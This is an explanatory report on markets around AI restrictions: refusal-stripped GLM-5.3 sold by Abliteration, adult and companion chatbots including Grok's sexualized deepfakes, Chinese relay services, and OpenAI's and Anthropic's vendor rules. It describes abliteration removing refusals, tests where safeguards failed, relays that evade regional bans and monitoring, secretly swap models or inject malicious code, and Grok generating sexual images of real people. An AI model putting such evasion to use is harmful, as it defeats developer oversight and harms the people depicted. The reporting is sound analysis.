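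So far there is little public evidence of the damage that critics predict. According to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out on October 6 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the GLM-5.3 model, more than a month after its release. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is only slightly reassuring, because victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used, and a month is a short time for an attack to be planned, carried out and traced.

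Large developers also stand to gain from public concern about open models. Wright argues that the fears are at least as much about winning the AI race within the United States as about safety. The companies' public positions have roughly matched their interests. In July, when the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on domestic use of Chinese open models, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter defending open weights. Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face endorsed the letter, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a warning about open models with strong cyber skills three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

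Anthropic's tests deserve some caution. Fasano and colleagues report that the attacks that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against Claude with its safeguards on, a safety finding that also promotes Claude. One of the techniques Anthropic used on GLM-5.3 was abliteration, which outsiders cannot try on Claude because they do not have its parameters. The contrast therefore partly reflects the difference between open and closed models, and is weaker evidence of how well each company trained its model to refuse.

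The central finding also has support from outside Anthropic. The US government's testing center, CAISI, rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in September, and Z.ai had delayed the release because of what the model could do. Huang and the other signatories have interests as well, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and Hugging Face hosts the files. Commercial motives on both sides are a reason to check their evidence, but the question of whether it is wise to sell an unrestricted model to an unidentified customer is separate.

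### Who could stop Abliteration

Abliteration relies on major cloud providers for hosting and on Stripe for payment processing, according to *Security & Privacy at abliteration.ai*. Any of these companies could stop serving Abliteration if their terms allow, and a cloud provider could interrupt the service immediately. Z.ai has much less influence over Abliteration because of the license.

Shutting down one vendor would not end the sale of these models. In October, AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* offered altered versions of GLM-5.3 and a DeepSeek model from several providers through a single connection. AllModels is an intermediary like Ask Sage, so a customer who lost access to Abliteration could probably find a replacement there the same day.

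A rule for every company that runs such models for others would be harder to avoid. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorist misuse of AI from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, calls for legal obligations that extend to these companies. It also found that almost a third of the responses in its tests gave meaningful help with preparing terrorist activity despite the models' safeguards, so refusals alone are unreliable protection. Requiring these companies to verify customers and keep records would address a different weakness, and honest testers could still ask for attack code. The requirement would not cover people who download a model and run it on their own hardware.

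## Adult content and companion services

British law and many US states require sellers of pornography to check their customers' ages. AI developers' own rules on sexual content vary widely. Anthropic prohibits it. OpenAI lists no general ban but has so far kept most of it out of ChatGPT. SpaceXSI, the Elon Musk company formerly called xAI, has sold it as a feature of its chatbot, Grok.

### What three developers prohibit

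Anthropic's ban covers depictions of sex acts, content about fetishes or fantasies, and erotic chat. Read literally, it applies to both a novelist's love scene and a companion app, where users talk to an invented partner or friend. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of November's changes as clarifications, and the ban is still in force. Anthropic names verified-access programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences, but none that an adult business could apply to.

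| Developer | Sexual content about fictional adults | Real people | Minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Prohibited if explicit | No intimate imagery without consent | No sexual content, including in fiction |
| OpenAI | No general ban, but no sexual violence | No intimate content without consent | No sexual content, and no exposing minors to it |
| SpaceXSI | No general ban | No undressing of real people and no pornographic likenesses | No sexualizing of children |

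A company could read OpenAI's policy as allowing an erotic story app for adults, provided the app keeps children out. But a model can still refuse requests that the policy allows.

### The adult mode that OpenAI shelved

In February 2025, OpenAI loosened its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, to permit written erotica in appropriate contexts (Fortune, 2025). That October, chief executive Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would hold sexually explicit conversations with adults. OpenAI planned to launch this "adult mode" in December, then moved it to early 2026, and in March of that year postponed it indefinitely.

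The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes several problems, including a technical one. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and when engineers retrained them on data that included it, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. Anthropic's altered copy of GLM-5.3 showed that removing nearly all of a model's refusals is fairly easy, but OpenAI had the harder job of removing only some.

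OpenAI's advisers on well-being unanimously opposed the plan. They feared that users would form unhealthy attachments, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". The company already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. Some investors thought the plan would bring in too little revenue to justify the risk to the company's reputation.

OpenAI also could not reliably tell who was an adult. It estimated age from how people used ChatGPT instead of checking everyone's identity. The Next Web puts the error rate at about 10% of users, while The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the system took about 12% of minors for adults. The second figure is more useful because mistaking a minor for an adult does much more damage than the reverse. ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a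 week, so a 12% error rate would have let about 12 million of them through.

In August 2026, OpenAI also began using its age estimates to move every user it identified as under 18 to a version of ChatGPT without romantic language, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Two months later, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media found that the version's protections did not work as promised, Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*. In September, the adult mode still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

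### Grok's erotic companions and the images of real people

Customers whom Anthropic or OpenAI turns away can go to another large developer, since Grok offers companion characters that engage in explicit roleplay. Common Sense Media (2026) found that users could unlock special clothing for a character by raising their "relationship level" and keeping up daily streaks, and that the app sent notifications prompting users to continue sexual scenes. In long conversations, even companions meant for teenagers began giving explicit replies to teen accounts. The advocacy group's tests show what Grok could do in January 2026, but they don't measure how many teenagers received such replies.

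xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), in the version from April, let people use Grok from the age of 13 with a parent's permission. The terms warned that some features might produce "sexual situations" and urged parents to monitor their teenagers.

The people harmed most had never used Grok. In December 2025, xAI gave all users tools to generate and edit images, and people used them to make fake sexual pictures of real women and, in some cases, children. A campaign group estimated that Grok had produced three million explicit images, more than 20,000 of them allegedly depicting children, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

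xAI first limited image generation to paying users. On January 14 it said it had blocked everyone on X, Musk's social network, from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, as reported in Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Musk has defended nudity in pictures of imaginary adults.

A single ban on sexual content covers two different risks. An adult who writes an erotic story with a chatbot mainly risks harm to themselves, while a fake nude harms the person in it, whatever the user's age. Age checks would therefore not have prevented what happened with Grok.

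### Venice and Replika

Venice, founded in 2024, sells private access to AI with few filters. SiliconANGLE's *Venice raises $65M at $1B valuation for private, uncensored AI* (2026) reports that the company sends requests to more than 200 open and proprietary models for text, images, video and audio. Venice had 3.5 million registered users and about 45 employees in July 2026, and said it had become profitable in the first quarter.

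The sexual share of this business is hard to estimate. Venice's users also include people who, according to co-founder Jesse Proudman, want to ask medical and legal questions without leaving a record. AirDroid, which sells parental-control software, found that Venice required a paid subscription for explicit content. If so, Venice at least believes people will pay for it.

AirDroid also reports that Venice's terms set a minimum age of 13 and that AirDroid's tester saw no age check, with or without an account. Asking for payment keeps out some children but does not verify a subscriber's age.

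Venice says it builds in some safeguards against illegal activity. It keeps conversations on the user's own device and does not log prompts, so it can block a request as it arrives but has no records it could search for a user who has spent weeks trying to produce sexual images of children. The same lack of records protects adults whose sexual conversations would be humiliating if they leaked.

Replika, a companion app from the San Francisco company Luka, is older and has a longer record with regulators. Early versions used OpenAI's GPT-3, and Luka later moved to its own models. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, put its users at more than 30 million in 2024, but that count gives little indication of how many were active or paying.

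In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data, partly because its app did not check users' ages. Luka removed erotic roleplay for everyone that month. Many users were distressed, and some described the change as losing a partner. In March Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February. In 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million and found that its age checks were still inadequate.

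A specialist can evidently turn customers away as abruptly as a large developer can. The consequences may be worse with a companion app, because users lose something they were attached to, and another company's chatbot will not have the same memories or manner.

### Card networks, app stores and age laws

Banks and card networks have considerable power over adult businesses because most customers pay by card. Since 2021, Mastercard has required banks that serve adult sites to make sure the sites verify the age and identity of everyone depicted and review material before publishing it. These rules are designed for filmed performers and are hard to apply to companion services, because an invented character has no identity document and nobody can review a private conversation before it takes place.

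Card companies can also stop serving a firm. Civitai, a site where people share image models, lost card payments in May 2025 because its processor would not support explicit AI content. Venice is partly protected because developers can pay for computing capacity through its cryptocurrency, but its consumer subscriptions would be harder to replace.

The platforms adult creators use can impose further limits. Fansly, a subscription platform for adult content, banned photorealistic AI material in June 2025. *AI OnlyFans at $100M/year* (Asplund, 2026) says this left Fanvue as the only major platform of its kind to welcome entirely synthetic creators.

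Apple's rules forbid overtly sexual apps, including apps with explicit written descriptions. A company can avoid the rule by offering its service on a website, as Venice does, but this is less convenient and loses some customers. The rule has not kept Grok out of Apple's store. In October, SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) still appeared beside a link to Grok there.

Britain's Online Safety Act has required services with pornography to use "highly effective" age checks since July 2025. Ofcom, the regulator, accepts methods such as matching a face to an identity document or checking a credit card, but not a box that users tick to say they are 18. It can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. When Parliament passed the Act in 2023, its duty on services that publish their own pornography did not cover text alone. A text-only erotic chatbot could therefore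 fall outside that duty, although generating even one explicit image could make the duty apply.

In June 2025, the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age verification on commercial websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. That threshold suits a pornography site better than a general chatbot, which may produce a lot of explicit material that is still a small share of its output.

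California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. For users they know to be minors, they must also take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The protections for minors are weakened by the knowledge requirement, because a company that never asks users' ages can more easily say it did not know.

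### Virginia and Oregon sue over Grok

The clearest recent enforcement action is against a large developer. On November 23, 2026, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies over Grok under their states' consumer protection laws. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images made with AI* (2026) reports Virginia's allegation that the companies removed standard safeguards to win users for a lagging product. According to the complaint, Grok's instructions included "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean underage.

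Virginia also alleges that the companies' statements in January about blocking such images were false or misleading, because users could still make them in Grok's separate app and on its website. It argues that limiting the tool to subscribers merely made the images profitable. The state wants $2,500 for each willful violation, which could add up to a very large sum if a court counted each image as a violation.

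SpaceXSI replied that sexual content involving minors is abhorrent, that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics, and that it reports offenders to the police. It has also brought at least three federal lawsuits against users. No court has yet ruled on the states' claims.

Part of Virginia's case is that the companies didn't do what they promised. That argument would be harder to use against a firm that advertises weak filters. Laws that require particular safeguards, such as the British rule on age checks, don't depend on what a firm promised.

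### Do companion chatbots harm their users?

Both sides can cite research on companion chatbots. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by a team from MIT and OpenAI in which 981 adults used ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The team randomly assigned them to text or voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end.

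However, participants chose how long to use the chatbot, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The study randomly assigned the type of conversation. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce dependence. Every participant had a chatbot, so the study could not show whether they would have been better off without one.

Other studies found benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that a short conversation with a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as one with another person, and more than watching videos did. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3%, or about 30 people, said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. That is a serious benefit if they were right, but the survey had no comparison group, and anyone who had quit Replika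 after a bad experience was unlikely to be in it.

None of these studies isolated the effect of erotic chat, and all of them involved adults. They are poor evidence for or against the worries of OpenAI's advisers about sexual attachment. The long-term research that OpenAI says it is waiting for would fill a gap, but waiting also suits OpenAI because it has commercial reasons not to launch.

### Could OpenAI take these customers back?

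Of the three conditions for a lasting market, paying demand is the easiest to establish here. Sacra's *Fanvue* estimates that the platform's annual recurring revenue rose from $100 million at the end of 2025 to $200 million in May 2026. Fanvue keeps 20% of what its creators earn, so its customers spend several times its revenue. Some of that money goes to human creators, and Sacra does not estimate the share spent on synthetic ones. Even a small share would probably exceed any sales that Smack or EdgeRunner has disclosed.

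The substitutes are probably also good enough. Writing an erotic story does not require the most capable models, and a small mistake in one hurts nobody. No published test seems to compare these services with ChatGPT, but at least one leading developer's technology is already available to this market through Grok's companions.

Only the third condition is in doubt. OpenAI could release the feature in an ordinary app update, without rewriting its usage policy, negotiating a contract or asking a government for permission. The app has more than a billion weekly users, many of whom would then have no reason to pay a second company. Anthropic would first have to drop an explicit ban.

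Even with an adult mode, OpenAI would not win everyone back. It would have to ask some adults for proof of age, and people who chose Venice because it keeps no record are unlikely to provide identification. Replika's users may not want to start again with a new companion. The investors' objection also helps the specialists, because revenue too small to interest OpenAI can still support a company with 45 employees.

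## Relay services for users in unsupported countries

OpenAI and Anthropic refuse to serve people in China and Russia, regardless of what they want to ask. Businesses known as relays sell these people access to American models, often for much less than the official price. Buyers cannot be sure which model they are using, and the relay can read everything they send and receive.

### Who Anthropic excludes

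Anthropic says it leaves some countries off its supported list because of legal, regulatory and security risks. Its main worry about China is that the law there can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever its managers prefer. Anthropic also wants to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers.

Some Chinese companies kept using Claude through subsidiaries in other countries, so in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than 50% owned by entities in an unsupported region. The wording in force since November 12, 2026 is broader. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), it excludes businesses that are incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region, or that are controlled or majority-owned by people or organizations there.

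Suppose a Beijing company owns 70% of a Dutch holding company, which owns 60% of a software firm in Singapore. The Beijing company's share of the Singapore firm is 70% of 60%, or 42%, which is below the threshold. But the Beijing company controls both firms, because it can outvote the holding company's other shareholders and the holding company can outvote the software firm's. The November wording therefore excludes the Singapore firm. The 2025 announcement also suggested that the firm was excluded, because it gave majority ownership as one example of control, but it left more room to argue about the 42%. If a second Chinese company bought 10% of the Singapore firm, Chinese ownership would reach 52%, and the firm would presumably fail the ownership test too.

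The Russian press treated the November wording as a new ban. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) reported that the wording would cut off organizations under Russian control, including those that reach Claude through cloud platforms. Anthropic calls the change a clarification. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) found that Anthropic's page of supported regions was the same in November as in May. The article adds that the rules also exclude people who work abroad for a company registered in Russia.

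Anthropic may be closing accounts that its rules allow. In October, Claude users complained that Anthropic had closed their accounts after they verified their identity with Russian documents, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), some holders of Chinese passports said they had lost access and others said they had kept it. Anthropic's rules depend on where people are and who owns their employer, and a passport proves neither. A Russian engineer who has moved to Berlin and works for a German firm should be able to use Claude under them. Anthropic may, however, have had other reasons for closing these accounts.

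### What a relay sells

A relay holds accounts with AI developers and gives each customer its own API key. The customer's software sends a request to the relay, which forwards it under one of the relay's accounts and passes back the answer, so the developer sees only the relay.

*80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security firm Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days of scanning data and later raised its count to more than 80,000. One seller may run many servers, so there are probably far fewer businesses than servers. Most of the servers ran one of two free programs, which suggests starting a relay takes little skill. In The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, an occupant of an ordinary office building in Beijing's university district says six of the building's roughly 30 tenants sell access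 to American models.

The relay b.ai is unusual in having a famous owner, Justin Sun, who founded the Tron blockchain. Sun launched b.ai on May 1, 2026, promising access to Claude, GPT, Gemini and the main Chinese models through a single key. Customers can log in with a blockchain address and pay anonymously, though b.ai also takes bank cards. Its size is hard to judge from the published figures, which measure use in tokens.

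| Date in 2026 | Registered users | Tokens on the busiest day | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 7 | 1.7 million | Not given | Sun |
| Early July | 2 million | 18.69 billion | Huxiu, which gives no source |
| Early September | 2.3 million | 1.33 trillion | b.ai's press release |

The first two rows come from Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a Chinese article on the relay business, and the third comes from *Cracking 1.33 Trillion Daily Tokens*. The July figures probably came from b.ai too, and no outsider seems to have checked any of them.

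Even if these figures are accurate, they are weak evidence of how many people pay. On its busiest day up to July, b.ai handled about 9,300 tokens (roughly 7,000 English words) per registered user. One person using a coding agent can use far more than that in an afternoon, so most of the accounts were probably idle. New users received 500,000 free points, which gave people a reason to register even if they didn't plan to keep using the service.

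By September the number of users had risen by 15%, and the record for daily traffic had risen about 71-fold. The company attributes the jump to its decision to offer some models free. Traffic over the 15 days it reported averaged about 546 billion tokens a day, well under half the record. b.ai also carries Chinese models, so its total does not measure demand for Claude or GPT.

Traders Union's *Justin Sun* reports Sun's claim that b.ai connects directly to the developers' official services. If that is true, its customers get the real models, but b.ai may still not be allowed to sell them. Anthropic forbids customers to give anyone access in breach of its regional rules, no matter how they got their own accounts. Since November 20, OpenAI has required services that offer direct access to its models to get its approval, and in Huxiu's view b.ai must either give up anonymity or stop offering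 GPT.

### How the price falls so low

OpenRouter, an established American service that also gives access to many developers' models, charges the developers' own prices and takes a 5.5% fee when customers add money to their accounts. The Chinese service EasyRouter advertises 15% off, and its founder says it gets discounts from cloud providers. Both prices are plausible for a company that pays its suppliers normally.

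Relays can be far cheaper than official access. Huxiu puts the price of access from pooled accounts at 5% to 30% of the official rate, and *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* (안, 2026), a Korean newspaper column on the Chinese market, gives 10%. A seller who paid the official rate would lose money on every request at those prices.

This is partly because developers sell the same models in two ways. Businesses usually pay per token, while subscribers pay a flat monthly fee and may use much more than that fee would buy at the per-token price. An article on the developer site BestHub estimates that OpenAI's $200 subscription includes use that would cost several thousand dollars at the per-token price, and that Anthropic's includes $400 to $600 worth. If the OpenAI figure is $4,000, a seller who could resell all of a subscription's use would break even at about 5% of the per-token price for OpenAI's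 models and 33% to 50% for Anthropic's.

These estimates are rough, and developers often change their allowances. But if they are roughly right, subscriptions alone cannot explain Claude at a tenth of its official price. Some sellers subsidize customers to grow quickly. Sun said b.ai was spending at least 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a day on subsidies. It also invests customers' unspent cryptocurrency deposits, so it can earn money from a customer without making a profit on the models. Other sellers depend on fraud, and somebody else bears the cost. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, from Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, adds that a relay may send the request to a cheaper model than the one the customer chose.

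### Testing which model answers

The best evidence of such swaps comes from researchers at CISPA, a German center for information security. Articles in Chinese and English often quote their findings that relayed models performed up to 47.21% worse than official ones and that 45.83% of identity tests failed. Both numbers come from a small sample, and they measure different problems.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched papers from two AI conferences held in 2024 and found 92 projects that used language models over a network and had published their code. Of these, 21 relied on at least one relay. By following the addresses in that code, they found 17 relays used in 187 papers, most of them by researchers in China and other places with restricted access. The operators of 15 of these relays did not properly identify themselves.

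The team tested three of the 17 relays between September and December 2025. They chose popular relays with a wide range of models and bought access to eight models from each, for 24 combinations of relay and model. The models came from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The team put the same questions to each relay and to the developer's official service, and averaged the results of three runs.

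The largest measured gap in accuracy between the official services and the relays was 47.21 percentage points. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the official service and about 37% through the relays. The worst relay gave 56% fewer correct answers. Most results were much better. On tests of advanced mathematics and science, the three relays trailed the official services by an average of 2.64, 6.46 and 9.81 points.

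The team identified the models behind each relay by their writing habits, which are recognizable for every model. They sent each relay a fixed set of questions, and a program picked the known model whose answers were most similar. When they tested the program on services whose models they knew, it was right 96% of the time and wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time. Eleven of the 24 combinations (45.83%) failed. Error in the method could explain one of those failures but is unlikely to explain all eleven.

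| What the answers resembled instead | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A small open-weight model from another developer | 4 | GPT-4o-mini resembled Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B |
| A larger or newer model from the same developer | 4 | GPT-5-mini resembled GPT-5 |
| A model without the extra reasoning the customer paid for | 2 | DeepSeek-Reasoner resembled DeepSeek-Chat |
| A different version of the same model | 1 | DeepSeek-Chat resembled a release from March 2025 |

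Only about half of the failures look like a customer receiving a worse model. Four look like upgrades, perhaps because the relay had stopped offering the cheaper model and sent every request to its successor. One relay still profited from such a swap because it charged about seven times the official price for the older model.

Two of the apparent downgrades are also doubtful. At two relays, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model, yet it scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics competition. A model as small as GLM-4-9B could not have scored that high. The relays may have used a stronger model that the program could not recognize.

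Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model behind the 47-point gap, passed the identity test at all three relays. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the relays were using the real model with its reasoning turned off or cut short to save money. All three scored almost the same, so they may also have shared a supplier. A customer who confirmed the model's identity would still have missed the problem. Paying more would not have helped either, since the team found no link between a relay's price and its accuracy.

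The team did not test Claude, although it seems to be the model Chinese buyers most often seek from relays. They could not have tested b.ai, which did not exist yet. They warn against applying their results to the 14 relays they left out. The audit is good evidence that relays sometimes sell something other than what they advertise, but not that nearly half of them do.

### Privacy and the missing customer

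A customer's questions, documents and code pass through the relay, which can copy or change them. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of State Security warned developers in June 2026 about privacy breaches and illicit trade in data. The ministry has its own reasons to steer people away from American AI, but independent research supports the warning. According to Huxiu, *Your Agent Is Mine* tested 28 paid relays and 400 free ones. Nine inserted malicious code into their replies, 17 tried to use cloud passwords the researchers had planted, and one stole cryptocurrency.

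That is a small share of 428 relays, but a customer cannot easily tell which ones they are. The danger is greatest with a coding agent, which may run whatever code comes back, whereas a chatbot user can at least read a bad answer before acting on it.

Relays also weaken the developer's safety monitoring. If one customer repeatedly asks for help with a weapon, the developer sees those requests mixed with other customers' requests for help with homework and software. If it closes the account, it cuts off the harmless users, and the dangerous one moves to another of the relay's accounts. The developer cannot report someone to the police if it cannot identify them, and it cannot tell that a user is a child or ask a security tester for proof of authorization.

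The developer's filters still work on requests that reach its models. When Zhang and colleagues sent the three relays harmful requests in disguised forms, the relays were not generally more dangerous than the official services. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave clearly less harmful answers through all three relays than the official service did. GPT-5-mini's score for harmful answers rose at one relay in one test, but only from 0.02 to 0.04. But if a relay substitutes another developer's model, the original developer's filters don't apply.

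### Security, copying or revenue?

Anthropic says its ownership rule is for security, which is believable because a company interested only in revenue would have kept the customers it excluded, who were paying full price. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*, an executive estimated the loss in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and accepted that rivals might win the business.

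Relays limit the security benefit of Anthropic's restrictions. A Chinese intelligence service can buy from one as easily as a student can, and Anthropic then knows less about its user than if it had sold the access directly. The restrictions are more effective against large companies, which have more to lose from breaking a contract, though even they may not always comply. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, writes that Anthropic stepped up detection after reports of indirect use by firms including Ant Group and ByteDance.

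Protection against copying better explains the attention to heavy users. Markovic reports that the US agencies CISA, NSA and FBI warned in September that Chinese AI companies were running large distillation campaigns against American models. Team Cymru found 17 relays that sent about 81 gigabytes to Anthropic in eight days and received about 1.4 gigabytes back. It said this could fit large-scale automated querying, but it could not see the contents. Ordinary programming could produce the same pattern, because a coding agent repeatedly sends long files and gets short edits back.

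Copying is also a commercial concern, since a copied model competes with the original. Anthropic mentioned both military use and competition with American companies in its 2025 announcement. The company forbids all its customers, including American ones, to train models on Claude's answers without permission, so the country rule is an extra barrier to copying. It is a rather crude one, since it also stops many Chinese firms that have no interest in building a model.

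Revenue best explains why AI developers fight cheap resale. A flat-rate subscription is profitable only if most subscribers use less than their allowance, and a reseller tries to use all of it. A relay that pays the metered price doesn't reduce profits in this way. Anthropic's policy specifically bans services in every country from sending requests through consumer subscriptions.

Huxiu offers a more cynical theory of why OpenAI approved some intermediaries instead of banning them all. In its view, relays bring OpenAI money from people it cannot serve directly, handle small and risky customers for it, and could report attempts at copying. Huxiu admits that part of this is speculation. It also assumes that OpenAI could easily eliminate relays, and compares the company to the imperial court in the Chinese novel *Water Margin*, which recruits a band of outlaws. The comparison doesn't fit that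 assumption well, because the court in the novel recruits the outlaws after its armies have twice failed to defeat them.

Team Cymru's data suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic are in a similar position, and may seem to tolerate relays partly because they lack the means to stop them. The first 10,867 relays were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so no single company could shut most of them down. Team Cymru gave the relays' addresses to the affected developers, which can block them, but a seller can quickly open a new relay.

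Chinese authorities could do more than the developers to stop relay services, since many of the sellers and buyers are under their jurisdiction. Zhang and colleagues think the sellers also break Chinese rules on AI services. Four of the 17 relays they identified have closed, for unknown reasons, and left their customers without service.

Competition may hurt relays more than enforcement does. People in China can use GLM and other Chinese models legally and cheaply, without sending their work through a stranger's server. Even so, IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) reported in October that the trade was growing rapidly. Many buyers evidently still think Claude is better by enough to justify the risk.

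## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies require of vendors

OpenAI requires approval for services that give others direct access to its models. The rule applies to relays such as b.ai and to established American companies. It took effect on November 20, 2026, eight days after Anthropic's revised policy. Vendors that build ordinary products on GPT or Claude must also follow the two companies' policies, and those that sell to the police or the military face the most obstacles.

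### Approval for model-access intermediaries

OpenAI's new rule covers services the company calls "model-access intermediaries." EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave two examples: model routers, which send each request to one of several models, and AI gateways, which put many models behind a single connection.

Ordinary applications, such as a travel company's app that uses GPT to suggest hotels, do not need OpenAI's approval. The company would need approval if it sold its customers a key that let them send GPT any prompt. Many products fall between the two. A legal research tool might include a chat box that passes whatever a lawyer types to GPT, along with a menu for choosing another model. The lawyer then has almost direct access to GPT, even though it is through an application. OpenAI's policy contains no test for such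 cases, so a cautious vendor would ask OpenAI before launching.

OpenAI announced the rule on October 21, apparently in a post listed on its *Safety* page as "Broad access through consistent standards". Approved intermediaries must apply safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate and act on suspected misuse, and coordinate enforcement. Huxiu interprets the last requirement to mean that a user banned from one approved service should lose access to the others.

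According to Huxiu, the announcement distinguishes the refusals trained into a model, which also apply to a router's customers, from the monitoring and abuse investigations around the model. Much of the monitoring depends on knowing who is sending the requests, and when they come through a router, it is the router's operator who knows this.

These duties cost money, and a two-person startup may struggle to pay for an abuse team. Huxiu thinks the requirement could protect approved services from new competitors, and that the service with the best chance of approval is OpenRouter, whose purchase the payment company Stripe announced in August. OpenAI promised to base enforcement on documented conduct and risk, and to reconsider a restriction if a company made meaningful changes, but it gave few details of how this would work.

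OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) states that express permissions in existing agreements remain valid, so an intermediary that already had written permission to pass on access can presumably continue without applying.

### From app review to monitoring and back

The changelog at the end of OpenAI's policy shows that the company used to review ordinary applications too. In February 2021 it clarified that it did not permit tools for generating tweets and Instagram posts. Later that year its guidelines listed uses it almost always approved and others it disallowed. It reorganized these rules as "App Review" in March 2022.

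OpenAI abandoned this system within the year. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval after submitting an application. Two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register applications and said it would look for violations through automated and manual monitoring.

Monitoring costs much less than reviewing every application, and it works reasonably well when each application has its own account, because OpenAI can see all of a product's requests together and suspend the product if they break the rules. A router makes this harder because thousands of applications may share its account. The 2026 rule again requires prior approval for companies that stand between OpenAI and those applications, while most developers can still launch without it.

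The same revision, from November 2026, added law enforcement to the uses that require prior approval under OpenAI's policy. The October 2025 version already required approval for national security and intelligence uses. These requirements depend on what the customer is doing, so they also apply to products that are exempt from the intermediary rule.

### Anthropic's rules on resale and high-risk advice

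Anthropic's policy forbids customers from reselling Claude or passing on access "through unauthorized means", which include sending requests through consumer subscriptions and misrepresenting the product that sends them. The policy has no separate approval rule for routers, but this ban means that a router offering Claude needs either Anthropic's authorization or a supplier that has it.

Anthropic's policy binds end users directly, whereas OpenAI's contracts rely more on the vendor to control them. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Business Terms*, its contract for businesses, made the vendor responsible for everything end users did through the vendor's application and barred it from letting them break the usage policy. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also require companies that build on its models to make sure their end users follow the technical documentation. The difference is small in practice,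 because either developer can cut off the vendor when an end user misbehaves.

Anthropic has special requirements for advice and decisions that could seriously affect someone's life, in areas such as medicine, credit, housing and employment. If a landlord uses a product built on Claude to rank rental applications, for example, a qualified person must review the ranking before the landlord acts on it, and must have the authority to change it. The landlord must also tell applicants that AI contributed to the decision, but does not have to name Claude.

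The requirements do not apply to general information, such as an explanation of what a housing law means. Anthropic also lets customers skip human review for some decisions that wholly favor the person affected. For example, an insurer may pay a claim in full without human review, but needs it to reduce or reject a claim. The exception saves work where a mistake would mostly hurt the company that made it.

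OpenAI also requires human review for high-stakes actions in many of the same areas, and it requires a licensed professional to be involved when a product gives tailored advice that legally requires a license. Unlike Anthropic's usage policy, OpenAI's has no general requirement to tell the person affected. OpenAI's previous policy required human review only for automated high-stakes "decisions", but the new one covers "actions", including transactions and submissions. The broader wording suits AI agents, which can now file forms as well as recommend what to write on them.

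### Four vendors under the two policies

Four imaginary vendors show how the rules fit together. The first three use GPT or Claude, and the fourth has downloaded an open-weight model.

| Vendor | Under OpenAI's policy | Under Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Model router | Needs approval as an intermediary | Needs authorization to resell |
| Police report-writing product | Exempt from the intermediary rule, but needs approval for law enforcement use | May be able to draft reports, but may not suggest decisions such as whom to arrest |
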